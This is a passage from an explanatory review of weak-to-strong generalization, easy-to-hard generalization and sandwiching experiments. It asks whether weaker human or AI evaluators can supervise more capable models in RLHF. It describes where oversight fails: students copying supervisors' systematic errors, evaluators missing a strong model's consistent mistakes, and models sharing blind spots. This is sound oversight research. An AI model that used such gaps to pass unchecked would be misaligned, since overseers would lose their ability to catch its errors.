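A student that only counts words can learn the rule exactly by putting a large weight on those two words and none on any others. It then reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, and can only guess when neither word appears. The student in the experiment was instead a simple classifier trained on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents texts with similar meanings in similar ways. Suppose a glowing review mentions a "horrible" villain, so the rule labels it negative. SentenceBERT represents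 this review much like other glowing reviews, most of which have the right label. The classifier can't easily learn the one wrong label without getting the similar reviews wrong too, which would increase its total training loss.

Lang and colleagues call the repair of wrong labels *pseudolabel correction*, and good performance on examples that the supervisor left unlabeled *coverage expansion*. Both depend on how closely the different groups of examples are connected. For pseudolabel correction, a number c measures how far the correctly labeled examples reach into the wrongly labeled ones. If c is 0.8, then a group containing half of the correctly labeled reviews has close paraphrases among at least 40% of the wrongly labeled ones. For a student that always gives a text and its paraphrases the same answer, they prove that, under some further conditions,

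student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c)

α is the supervisor's error rate and d is the share of labels that the student disagrees with. If c is zero, the student could be wrong wherever its supervisor is wrong and wherever the two disagree. As c rises, the limit on the student's error rate falls, and once it drops below α the student is sure to beat its supervisor.

The student did correct labels where c was high. Among negative reviews that the rule labeled, c was about 0.85. The rule got 11% of these reviews wrong, and the student got 4% wrong in the worst of five runs. Among positive reviews, c was only about 0.5, and the student's 35% error rate was no better than the rule's 33%. Among reviews that the rule left unlabeled, the student got about 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones wrong, where guessing would give 50%. This is a single small task, but it shows that the same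 student can correct one kind of mistake and copy another.

### How disagreement limits the gain

If students improve by rejecting some of their supervisor's labels, the amount of disagreement should tell us something about the improvement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that it does for tasks where the model predicts a number. They define the *misfit* as the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the weak labels, and show that

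student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's average squared error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

The proof is geometric. It represents each possible set of answers to the questions as a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their answers. The student can reach only some of these points. The theorem assumes that the reachable points include the correct answers and form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two reachable points is also reachable. Training moves the student to the reachable point nearest the supervisor. From there, the directions to the supervisor and to the correct answers form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct answers is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the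 inequality above.

Disagreement with the supervisor doesn't by itself show that the student is better, since a student that answered at random would also disagree often. The theorem works because the student can learn the correct answers but can't reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. If it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, training would make it do so, and both the disagreement and the guaranteed gain would be zero. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a more general version with an extra error term, in which disagreement guarantees a gain only when it exceeds that term.

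For classification, *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the student's error can be lower than its supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training reduces that disagreement, so too much training removes the room for improvement.

Burns and colleagues saw this on the ChatGPT comparisons, where students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen every example once. They couldn't have been memorizing repeated examples, so they were probably learning the supervisor's habits. Stopping training at the best moment, as judged by correct labels, typically added about 5 percentage points to the PGR on these comparisons and 15 on the language benchmarks. A theoretical study, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in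 Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), describes why stopping early can help. In its simplified networks, the student first learns the task-relevant parts of the supervisor's predictions, while the other parts have hardly begun to change.

A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, divide a supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, and so inherits, and a part it filters out. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also show that unlabeled data isn't always enough to tell which case applies. In one example, the questions, the weak labels and the trained student are identical under two possible sets of correct answers. Training reduces the error by 3 if one set is correct and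 increases it by 1 if the other is. Their results cover only linear students, but without some correct labels, anyone who supervises a model on questions nobody can answer may be unable to tell whether the training helped.

### What pretraining contributes

A very large model can represent almost anything, including its supervisor's mistakes. How easily it learns something depends on its pretraining, and several theories build on this.

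Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze a task with an easy part specific to it and a hard part shared with many other tasks. The supervisor can learn only the easy part. The student already has the hard part from pretraining and learns the easy part from the weak labels, so it ends up with both. In RLHF, the easy part might be the style evaluators prefer, and the hard part the ability to tell whether an argument is sound. Evaluators could then teach the style to a model that had already learned to judge arguments in pretraining.

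Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study how weak labels bring out a feature that pretraining has only roughly located. Their student is a small two-layer network learning to be a reward model. Pretraining has narrowed the feature to a limited set of directions without identifying which one it is. They prove that weak labels can identify the direction, and that the number of examples needed depends on the size of that set, not on the much larger space of all inputs. The student also keeps what it had already learned about other tasks. But the proof guarantees only that the student's error on the target task falls to roughly the supervisor's own. It therefore explains how rough labels can elicit a feature from relatively few examples, but says less about how a student surpasses its supervisor on the same task.

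An experiment by Burns and colleagues supports the idea of elicitation in real language models. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads an answer from a model's internal activity, on correct labels for some of the language benchmarks. The probe reached 72% accuracy on the student before any weak-label training. After they trained the student on weak labels, a new probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on correct labels. The probe was also clearly more accurate than the student's own output, so a student can copy mistakes in its answers while its internal representation of the task improves.

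Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of pretraining more directly in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, from early to late in pretraining, and trained each on labels from a supervisor with about a billion parameters. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is more helpful or more harmless. Students from the earliest versions did no better than the supervisor. Students from later versions did better, until their accuracy leveled off and fluctuated. Student accuracy rose with the accuracy of linear probes on the pretrained models, and probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation between Pythia versions on the harmlessness task.

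This shows that size alone isn't enough, though an early version of a large model is hardly a strong student. It would probably do badly with correct labels too, as the randomly initialized student does in Yao and colleagues' accompanying theory. The later results are more informative. Further pretraining didn't entirely remove the supervisor's influence on the students, and the researchers attribute the plateau to errors in the weak labels.

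### Same accuracy, different mistakes

If the student's ability to learn its supervisor's mistakes matters so much, equally accurate labels should produce very different students. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers on science questions. All the classifiers read the internal features of the same language model, but the weak supervisors could use only some features and the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student hardly improved on its supervisors, and it agreed with their labels more often than the labels were correct, so it must have copied some of their errors.

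The researchers then randomly reversed some labels in a correct set until the set was only as accurate as the supervisors' labels. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the labels from one of the original supervisors, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy, so it had removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

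Random errors average out because they don't favor any particular wrong pattern. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. If its errors are random, about 70% of the labels are right in every group of similar questions. With enough examples, the student learns to give the right answer a probability of 0.7, so it is always right if it picks the likelier answer. Suppose instead that the supervisor is always right on 70% of topics and always wrong on the rest. A student that can tell the topics apart learns to be wrong on the same 30%, and more labels make it more confident in those mistakes.

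Burns and colleagues repeated the comparison with full language models. For each dataset, they made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak model, reversing the labels on random questions, on the longest or shortest questions, or on those where the strong model was least or most sure. The PGR varied enormously between these sets. When the errors were on the longest questions, which are easy to recognize, the student soon began copying the errors. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak model's errors, it typically improved for a while and then began to copy them.

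The most extreme test made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that gave the weak model's verdict and asked what the student thought. The average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed a real gain. The students had the same pretraining and knowledge as before, but that was not enough, because they could now fit the labels more simply by repeating the verdict in the prompt.

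This complicates the elicitation explanation, because weak feedback can bring out what a model knows only if the model can fit the feedback more easily by using that knowledge than by modeling the evaluator.

Ordinary supervisors make systematic mistakes that the student isn't told about. Many come from shortcuts, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them, which fails for a cow on a beach. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyzes students that rely less on such shortcuts than their supervisors do. If unusual cases are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels, the student always gains once it has enough weak labels. If the two proportions differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels. Experiments on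 several image datasets agreed with the theory. When the proportions differed widely, retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident helped.

In RLHF, a similar mismatch can arise unintentionally. Evaluators learn shortcuts from the answers they usually see, and training then changes the kind of answers the model gives.

### Larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students gave the same answers as their supervisors on test questions less often than smaller students did, even though larger students have more capacity to model a supervisor. The decline was especially steep on questions that the supervisor got wrong. Agreement also fell with student size on the chess puzzles and the ChatGPT comparisons. Under plain training, though, agreement was still high, often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70% of the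 time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of questions, which is a third of the supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss reduced agreement further, mainly by reducing the copying of mistakes.

This is encouraging for weak supervision, at least when the supervisor is a small language model. A small model's errors seem to be unusual and hard for larger students to fit, and pretraining didn't specifically teach the students to predict them. But pretraining text is full of human errors, and Burns and colleagues expect future models to imitate human supervisors easily, though they haven't measured this. Their trend also covers only one family of models, and we don't know whether it would hold, flatten or reverse if people supplied the labels.

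Using AI models as evaluators may not avoid the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that different models' mistakes are becoming more similar. Li and Cai cite it and note that gains from weak supervision depend on how well the supervisor and student complement each other, not just on accuracy. An evaluator can't correct misconceptions it shares with the policy, even if it is accurate elsewhere.

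### What this means for evaluator advantage

In the earlier model of selection between two answers, a policy that is right 60% of the time would gain 9.6 points of accuracy if an evaluator who picks correctly from 70% of mixed pairs (q = 0.7) made every choice herself. In RLHF, however, a reward model trained on her choices picks the answers, and its accuracy can differ from hers.

If her mistakes are random, a reward model with enough comparisons can learn to prefer the right answer every time. Its q is then 1, and accuracy rises by 24 points, to 84%. If she is always right on 70% of topics and always wrong on the others, a reward model that learns her pattern has a q of 0.7 overall. Accuracy rises by 24 points on the topics she understands and falls by 24 points, to 36%, on the others. The average gain is still 9.6 points.

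So two evaluators with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how useful they are for training. An evaluator who is often careless may train a policy that is far better than she is, while a more accurate one who is consistently fooled by a certain kind of answer can make the policy worse at that kind. A narrowing gap between evaluator and policy is most worrying if the evaluator's remaining mistakes are consistent. That seems likely, because adding comparisons and evaluators averages out random mistakes but not a bias that everyone shares.

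But random errors can also do harm. In Tao and Li's experiment, random reversals did more harm than the small teacher's disagreements with people, because the teacher mostly disagreed about near-ties. Random errors also average out only when there are enough similar examples to outweigh them. The harm an evaluator's errors do therefore depends on how frequent and consistent they are, and on how much worse the answer she wrongly prefers is.

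### Had the students already seen the answers?

The other worry about these experiments is *pretraining leakage*. The students were pretrained on so much competent human work that weak labels may only have brought out what they had already learned from it. The pretraining data very probably included simple science questions like those in the benchmarks.

Burns and colleagues tried to rule this out with an experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier, and the students used features from DINO, a family of models pretrained on images without category labels. AlexNet labeled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each student's features to predict AlexNet's labels and tested it on another 10,000 photographs.

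| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, although their pretraining included no examples of image classification. This shows that a student can outdo its supervisor without having seen correct answers in pretraining. The stronger student gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own potential, and it still fell well short of that potential.

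But people can easily tell a goldfish from a teapot, and photographs of the same kind of object resemble one another even without labels, so the pattern the weak labels pointed to was already prominent in the data. A superhuman judgement about a research plan or a large program might not correspond to an obvious grouping. The researchers also kept the students' features fixed and trained only the final classifier, which left less room for copying AlexNet's mistakes than full training would have. The experiment addresses the worry that the students had seen labeled answers, but superhuman knowledge may still be less accessible.

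The Pythia and OLMo experiments don't settle the question either, because longer pretraining both improves a model's internal features and shows it more human answers. Either effect could explain why later versions outperformed their supervisor.

Leakage is a problem for extending the result to tasks that no person has done well, but it matters much less for explaining RLHF's past success. The models behind the first assistants were also trained on enormous amounts of competent human writing, and evaluators mostly asked them for things that people already do well. If weak labels work by bringing out what a model learned from good human work, RLHF may have worked the same way.

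## Is it enough to have an evaluator who is reliable only on easy cases?

An evaluator who is reliable only on easy cases is sometimes enough. A model trained on easy questions with correct answers often does nearly as well on somewhat harder questions as a model trained on those harder questions. The benefit shrinks as the gap in difficulty grows, and can disappear on the hardest questions. A reward model trained on easy problems can also help pick out good answers to harder ones, but it makes more mistakes on them.

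The question matters for RLHF because people don't lose their advantage over the model on every prompt at once. A grader who can tell which of two news summaries is better may do no better than chance when comparing two proofs in number theory. If feedback on the summaries also improved the model's proofs, developers wouldn't need graders who can judge proofs. Easy-to-hard experiments test whether training on easy prompts carries over to hard ones.

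Checking solutions gets harder as the problems get harder. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level mathematical training to find the first mistake in language models' solutions. On competition problems, the annotators hesitated when they weren't sure of the right approach, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Even with these, the first three annotators all agreed on only 48% of the flawed solutions to the hardest problems, compared with 67% for grade-school problems.

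### Training on easy questions

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested models on four sets of questions. They sorted the questions by seven measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps, and how badly smaller models did. The measures correlated only weakly with one another, but under nearly every measure, models did worse on harder questions.

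To score the results, they used the *supervision gap recovered* (SGR):

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

If a model's score on hard test questions is 50% without training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, the SGR is 80%. Unlike the PGR, the SGR excludes what the model could already do before training.

In the main experiment, the "training" was eight or ten solved examples in the prompt of Llama-2-70B, a model that had only been pretrained.

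| Question set | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% (± 10) |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | High school | College | 97% (± 59) |
| StrategyQA, trivia | Combine 1–2 facts | Combine 4–5 facts | 72% (± 93) |
| GSM8K, word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% (± 60) |

Only the ARC estimate is precise. The other intervals are very wide, partly because each of those datasets had only a few hundred hard test questions, and the StrategyQA interval includes zero. Finetuning on 160 examples also gave an SGR of 70% to 100% on every dataset except GSM8K, where easy examples did worse.

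These results fit the elicitation explanation well. On GSM8K as a whole, eight randomly chosen examples raised accuracy from 5% to 56%. Eight word problems are too few to teach arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples bring out knowledge more or less regardless of its difficulty. They also tried trivially simple questions in the same format. Accuracy depended on which examples they used, so the examples did more than show the model how to lay out an answer.

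The effect weakened over larger gaps. On college science questions, the SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

Burns and colleagues found a sharper limit in chess. Each puzzle on Lichess has an Elo rating, which rises when players fail to solve it and falls when they succeed. The researchers finetuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and compared them with the same models before finetuning. Finetuning raised average accuracy across all puzzles, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, the finetuned models did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

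Training on easy puzzles made the models better at easy puzzles but not at hard ones. If the training had simply brought out whatever chess the models already knew, they should have improved on hard puzzles too. They may have learned to look for the kind of move that solves an easy puzzle, which is often the wrong move in a hard one.

The same team also sorted language questions by the smallest model that could reliably answer them. They kept the number of training examples fixed and used only correct labels. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples into training, so models generally did worse when trained only on easy ones. Large models trained on easy examples still often did well. Results looked better when GPT-4 rated the difficulty, but its ratings were noisy, and some hard questions may have ended up in the easy set.

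### Hard for people or hard for models?

School grades and Elo ratings measure what people find difficult. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured what models find difficult instead. They collected the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each of six benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing:

P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

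θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with a model competing against a question instead of one answer against another. When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance.

One study divided each benchmark into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, finetuned seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, training on the easiest group helped with other easy groups, but the benefit faded quickly from about the middle of the range. Across the benchmarks, models sometimes did worse than they had without training when the training and test groups were far apart in difficulty. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

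Difficulty for humans was only weakly related to difficulty for models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between answer length and difficulty for models in one mathematics benchmark. In the same benchmark, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models. Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier studies overestimated easy-to-hard generalization because many of their "hard" questions were easy for models.

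That can't be the whole explanation, since Hase and colleagues also got high SGRs when they used smaller models' performance to measure difficulty. The two teams also started from different models. Hase's main model had only been pretrained, so a few examples could bring out a lot of ability it already had, while Kordi's models had already learned to follow instructions and had less left to gain. On ARC, for example, training on any one difficulty group led to almost no improvement on the others, whether easier or harder. This looks more like the models had little room to improve than like a specific failure to generalize from easy to hard.

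The training method may matter too. Kordi and colleagues used ordinary supervised finetuning, which was the only method in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) that failed to improve performance on harder versions of the same tasks. Reinforcement learning worked best. But *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used reinforcement learning at five levels of difficulty and found that models trained on the easier levels did not generalize to the harder ones.

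In RLHF, a question's difficulty for people determines how good its labels are, and its difficulty for the model determines how far training has to generalize. The best case is a question that people can't judge but that is easy for the model, because training only has to get the model to give the answer it already has. Hase's results suggest that this often works. Questions that are hard for both are the stronger test, and the chess and Kordi results on them are discouraging.

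Pretraining leakage could also explain some of the good results. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule it out for any of their four question sets, and one of their models, Qwen-72B, appeared to have been trained on StrategyQA.

### Training the evaluator instead

All these experiments trained the policy, the model that answers the questions. RLHF also trains a reward model, and if checking is easier than answering, the reward model might carry over to hard problems better than the policy does. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. It treated levels 1–3 as easy and levels 4–5 as hard, and trained without any solutions or human judgements for the hard problems.

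The main evaluators were *process reward models*, which judge each step of a solution, whereas an *outcome reward model* judges the solution as a whole. A long solution to a level 5 problem contains many steps, such as expanding a bracket or substituting a value, that also occur in easier problems. A model that has learned to check such steps may therefore be able to check much of a solution it could not have written.

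Sun and colleagues found signs that outcome reward models also learn to judge the steps of a solution. They trained these models only on whether the final answer was right, but the models' scores agreed more closely with the step-by-step judgements than with the correctness of the final answer.

The first experiments used the evaluators to choose among many attempts at the same problem. Majority voting picks the most common final answer. Weighted voting counts each attempt in proportion to the reward model's score, so a few high-scoring solutions can outvote many low-scoring ones. Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on the hard problems. A reward model with 7 billion parameters improved the choice even among answers from a 34-billion-parameter model. The best combination of models trained on easy problems solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test, with 1,024 attempts at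 each problem.

The approach also worked for programming. A 34-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each interview-level problem, and an evaluator trained only on introductory problems chose one. The chosen programs solved 10.7% of the problems, compared with 6.0% when the model wrote only one program for each. A perfect evaluator would have reached about 18%.

Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalize from easy problems to hard ones better than generators, the models that write the answers. If so, a reward model trained on people's judgments of easy problems could keep an advantage over the generator on problems that those people could not judge.

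### Do evaluators really carry over better?

The evidence for the comparison is weaker than the evidence that evaluators help. It rests mainly on the larger gain from weighted voting on hard problems, but that gain also depends on how much room there is for improvement. Suppose majority voting solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, and a perfect evaluator could raise these figures to 95% and 60%. An evaluator that achieves all of the possible gain on easy problems but only a third of it on hard ones adds five points on the easy problems and ten on the hard ones, even though it is much worse at judging the hard ones.

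Sun and colleagues compared generators trained on easy problems with generators trained on all problems, and the easy-trained ones lost little or nothing on hard problems. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 12.2% of the hard problems after finetuning on easy ones, compared with 9.9% after finetuning on all levels and 13.0% after finetuning on hard problems alone. With better training solutions, the figures were 14.9%, 13.7% and 15.3%. Their re-ranking experiments didn't include evaluators trained on all problems, so they don't show whether evaluators carry over from easy to hard problems even better than generators do.

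They then used the reward model in reinforcement learning, which is closer to RLHF. They trained the 7-billion-parameter policy on both easy and hard problems, but on the hard ones its only reward came from the reward model trained on easy problems.

| Training | Levels 1–3 solved | Levels 4–5 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning only | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Plus reinforcement learning on easy problems, with correct answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
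| Plus reinforcement learning on all problems, with correct answers | 42.0% | 10.7% |
| Plus reinforcement learning on all problems, with the easy-trained reward model and correct answers to easy problems | 45.4% | 14.9% |

The last method did best, but nearly all of its improvement was on easy problems. The overall scores imply that about 260 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the rise from 12.2% to 14.9% on those is about seven problems. Its lead over reinforcement learning on easy problems alone is about two problems. When the policy began with better training solutions, the method raised the policy's score on hard problems from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three problems. These differences could easily be due to chance.

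Oddly, correct answers to the hard problems left the policy worse at them. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) points to a likely reason. When every attempt at a problem fails, they all get a reward of zero, and the policy has nothing to learn from. In that study, reinforcement learning on problems that a model had failed 64 times in a row brought little or no improvement. A policy that solves one hard problem in eight will often be in this position. Beating a policy trained with all the correct answers is therefore less impressive than it sounds, although a reward model that can tell a good failed attempt from a bad one is useful here.

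### Harder problems and stronger models

MATH is no longer a hard test. *Hard2Verify* (2025) lists a checking benchmark built on MATH problems as "Easy" and uses recent, open-ended competition problems instead. A current model would solve most of the level 4–5 problems in Sun's experiment before any training, leaving little to measure. The 2024 results therefore describe weak policies on problems that people could readily check. Tests with harder problems are more informative about evaluators.

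*ProcessBench* is one such test. Evaluators look for the first mistake in a solution, and their score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. Zheng and colleagues found that the reward models available in 2024 typically failed to generalize beyond GSM8K and MATH. They trained a better one with 7 billion parameters on human judgements of individual steps in solutions to MATH problems. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists its scores alongside those of two general-purpose OpenAI models:

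| Evaluator | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on MATH steps | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The reward model scored 18 points lower on Omni-MATH, the hardest set, than on MATH. Some of its accuracy clearly carried over to olympiad problems, but not all of it. The drop may be partly due to small errors adding up over long solutions. An evaluator that judges each step correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, will judge every step correctly in 90% of five-step solutions but in only 67% of twenty-step ones.

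The model o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, lost only 6.5 points over the same range without special training as an evaluator. General ability seems to have helped it more than training on labels for easier problems helped the reward model. This result is reassuring if developers can use an evaluator as capable as the policy, but less so if the evaluator has to be weaker.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates the difficulty of a problem from the strength of the model that answers it. Fifteen models judged one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On harder problems, the evaluators rejected correct answers more often. They tended to work out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems it was often wrong. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught.

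Wrong answers were harder to catch when they came from a stronger model. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. More capable evaluators helped little on hard mathematics problems, where accuracy leveled off at about 65% (chance is 50%).

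Sun and colleagues made the problems harder but kept the policy weak. If RLHF were used on a model that surpasses its evaluators, the prompts would be hard and the policy would be strong, so evaluators would make both kinds of mistake.

These mistakes affect training. *PRIME* (2026) measured how accurately different evaluators judged 2,530 difficult college-level solutions in mathematics and engineering. Their accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the variation in how well reinforcement learning worked with each one. If feedback only had to point in roughly the right direction, accuracy on hard cases should matter much less. The result supports the explanation that training works because evaluators judge well, at least for reinforcement learning on difficult technical problems.

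### Leaving out the cases that people can't judge

An evaluator who labels only easy cases, and labels them correctly, is less of a handicap than one who labels everything and gets the hard cases wrong. Burns and colleagues draw this distinction between their own experiments. Easy labels don't show the model what to do on hard questions, whereas the wrong labels in their weak-to-strong experiments train it to give wrong answers. Burns and colleagues don't know which situation future supervision will resemble more.

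Ordinary RLHF is closer to the second, because graders usually compare whatever answers they are given. But developers could move it towards the first by discarding comparisons that graders can't judge. For a fifth of the questions in the earlier example, graders chose correctly in only 30% of mixed pairs, and a round of selection reduced accuracy from 60% to 50.4%. Suppose developers drop those comparisons, and a reward model trained on the rest chooses correctly in 60% of mixed pairs on the same questions. A round of selection would then raise accuracy on them from 60% to 64.8%. The reward model would do better than the graders on these questions because it wasn't trained on the graders' wrong choices.

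Hase and colleagues found some support for training on easy questions. When they made 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels wrong, it gave better results on hard college questions than training on hard ones. Spending the budget on easy labels was also better more often than not when hard labels cost twice as much. But they set the errors at fixed rates and did not imitate the consistent mistakes of someone who is fooled by certain answers.

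It is hard to know which comparisons to discard. The *ProcessBench* annotators' hesitation suggests that people often notice when a problem is beyond them, and developers could let graders skip those problems. But people are less likely to hesitate over a wrong answer that seems obviously right. Easy prompts don't guarantee correct labels either, since Zhou's results suggest that a strong policy's mistakes are hard to catch on easy problems too. As the policy improves, graders will therefore start to mislabel answers to some of the prompts they consider easy.

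## Can assistance give a weaker evaluator its advantage back?

Assistance can give a weaker evaluator back part of its advantage. In one experiment, people who consulted an unreliable chatbot answered hard questions more accurately than they or the chatbot did alone. In another, weaker models were better at grading a stronger model's answers after reading a critique. But other people with similar help did no better than if they had accepted all of the model's answers.

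The supervisors in weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard experiments work alone, but a grader in RLHF may have a search engine, a list of criteria or a second model to consult. Sandwiching experiments test how much such help improves a weaker evaluator's judgment.

### Cotra's proposal

The idea comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She suggested that researchers practice on models that already know more than some of the people supervising them. Her example was GPT-3, which was trained on a vast amount of text about illness but tended to respond to a description of symptoms as a random internet user might. The challenge is for people who aren't doctors to get the model's best medical advice out of it.

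In a reply to a comment, Cotra agreed that the experts who check the result, in this case doctors, should be "completely and totally absent from the training process". She also wanted tasks that no program can score. Go would not qualify, because the outcome of a game already shows how well the model played.

One commenter doubted that this would be easy, because people have had the same problem for centuries. For example, a business owner who knows no law needs a good contract from a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants, and an owner who knows the law still usually gets a better one. Another commenter pointed out that researchers can turn capable people into non-experts by giving them too little time or withholding some of the facts.

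### People with an unreliable assistant

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first sandwiching experiment, a simplified version, at Anthropic. They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they couldn't read the whole story.

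The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. It had access to the story, but it often got the answers wrong. Participants could question it however they liked and restart the conversation when they suspected its earlier answers had led it into a mistake.

A data-labeling company recruited ten people, five for each set. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it. The researchers excluded the best unaided performer in each group because those two people outscored the model and so didn't count as non-experts. The existing answer keys took the place of the experts.

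| Who answered | MMLU exam questions | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

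On the MMLU exam questions, the average person and the model were equally accurate alone, and together they scored about 18 percentage points higher. That was almost ten points above the model's best result on its own. The combined vote closed about half of the remaining gap to the experts on MMLU and more than two-thirds of it on QuALITY.

Participants learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked separately whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time, and looked for inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched the text for it. Checking was easier than answering in this case, because finding a quoted sentence takes seconds.

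But the participants became too confident. Their combined vote had the highest possible confidence rating on 84 of the exam questions, and it was wrong on 19% of those. Some participants accepted false statements because the statements sounded plausible and they couldn't check them.

The researchers also told participants the correct answer after each question, which no supervisor of a superhuman model could expect. This probably had little effect on the scores, because accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average from the first half of the work to the second. A bigger limitation for the question about RLHF is that nobody graded the model's answers or trained it on the results. The experiment shows that a person and a model together can answer questions more accurately than the model alone, which is necessary for good feedback but doesn't guarantee it.

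### Did people evaluate the assistant or just fill in its gaps?

The participants could have done well without judging the assistant at all. They could have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias*. That paper's reanalysis of Bowman and colleagues' data found that people were less likely to get an exam question right if they had exchanged more than one message with the assistant. Longer conversations may have been about harder questions, but the pattern gives no sign that the scores rose because of cross-examination.

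A rough calculation shows how far the simple strategy could go. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share k of the exam questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. Her unaided accuracy is then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572

which gives k ≈ 0.43. If she answers those questions herself and copies a model that is right 57.2% of the time on the others, she scores 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The real participants averaged 75.4%.

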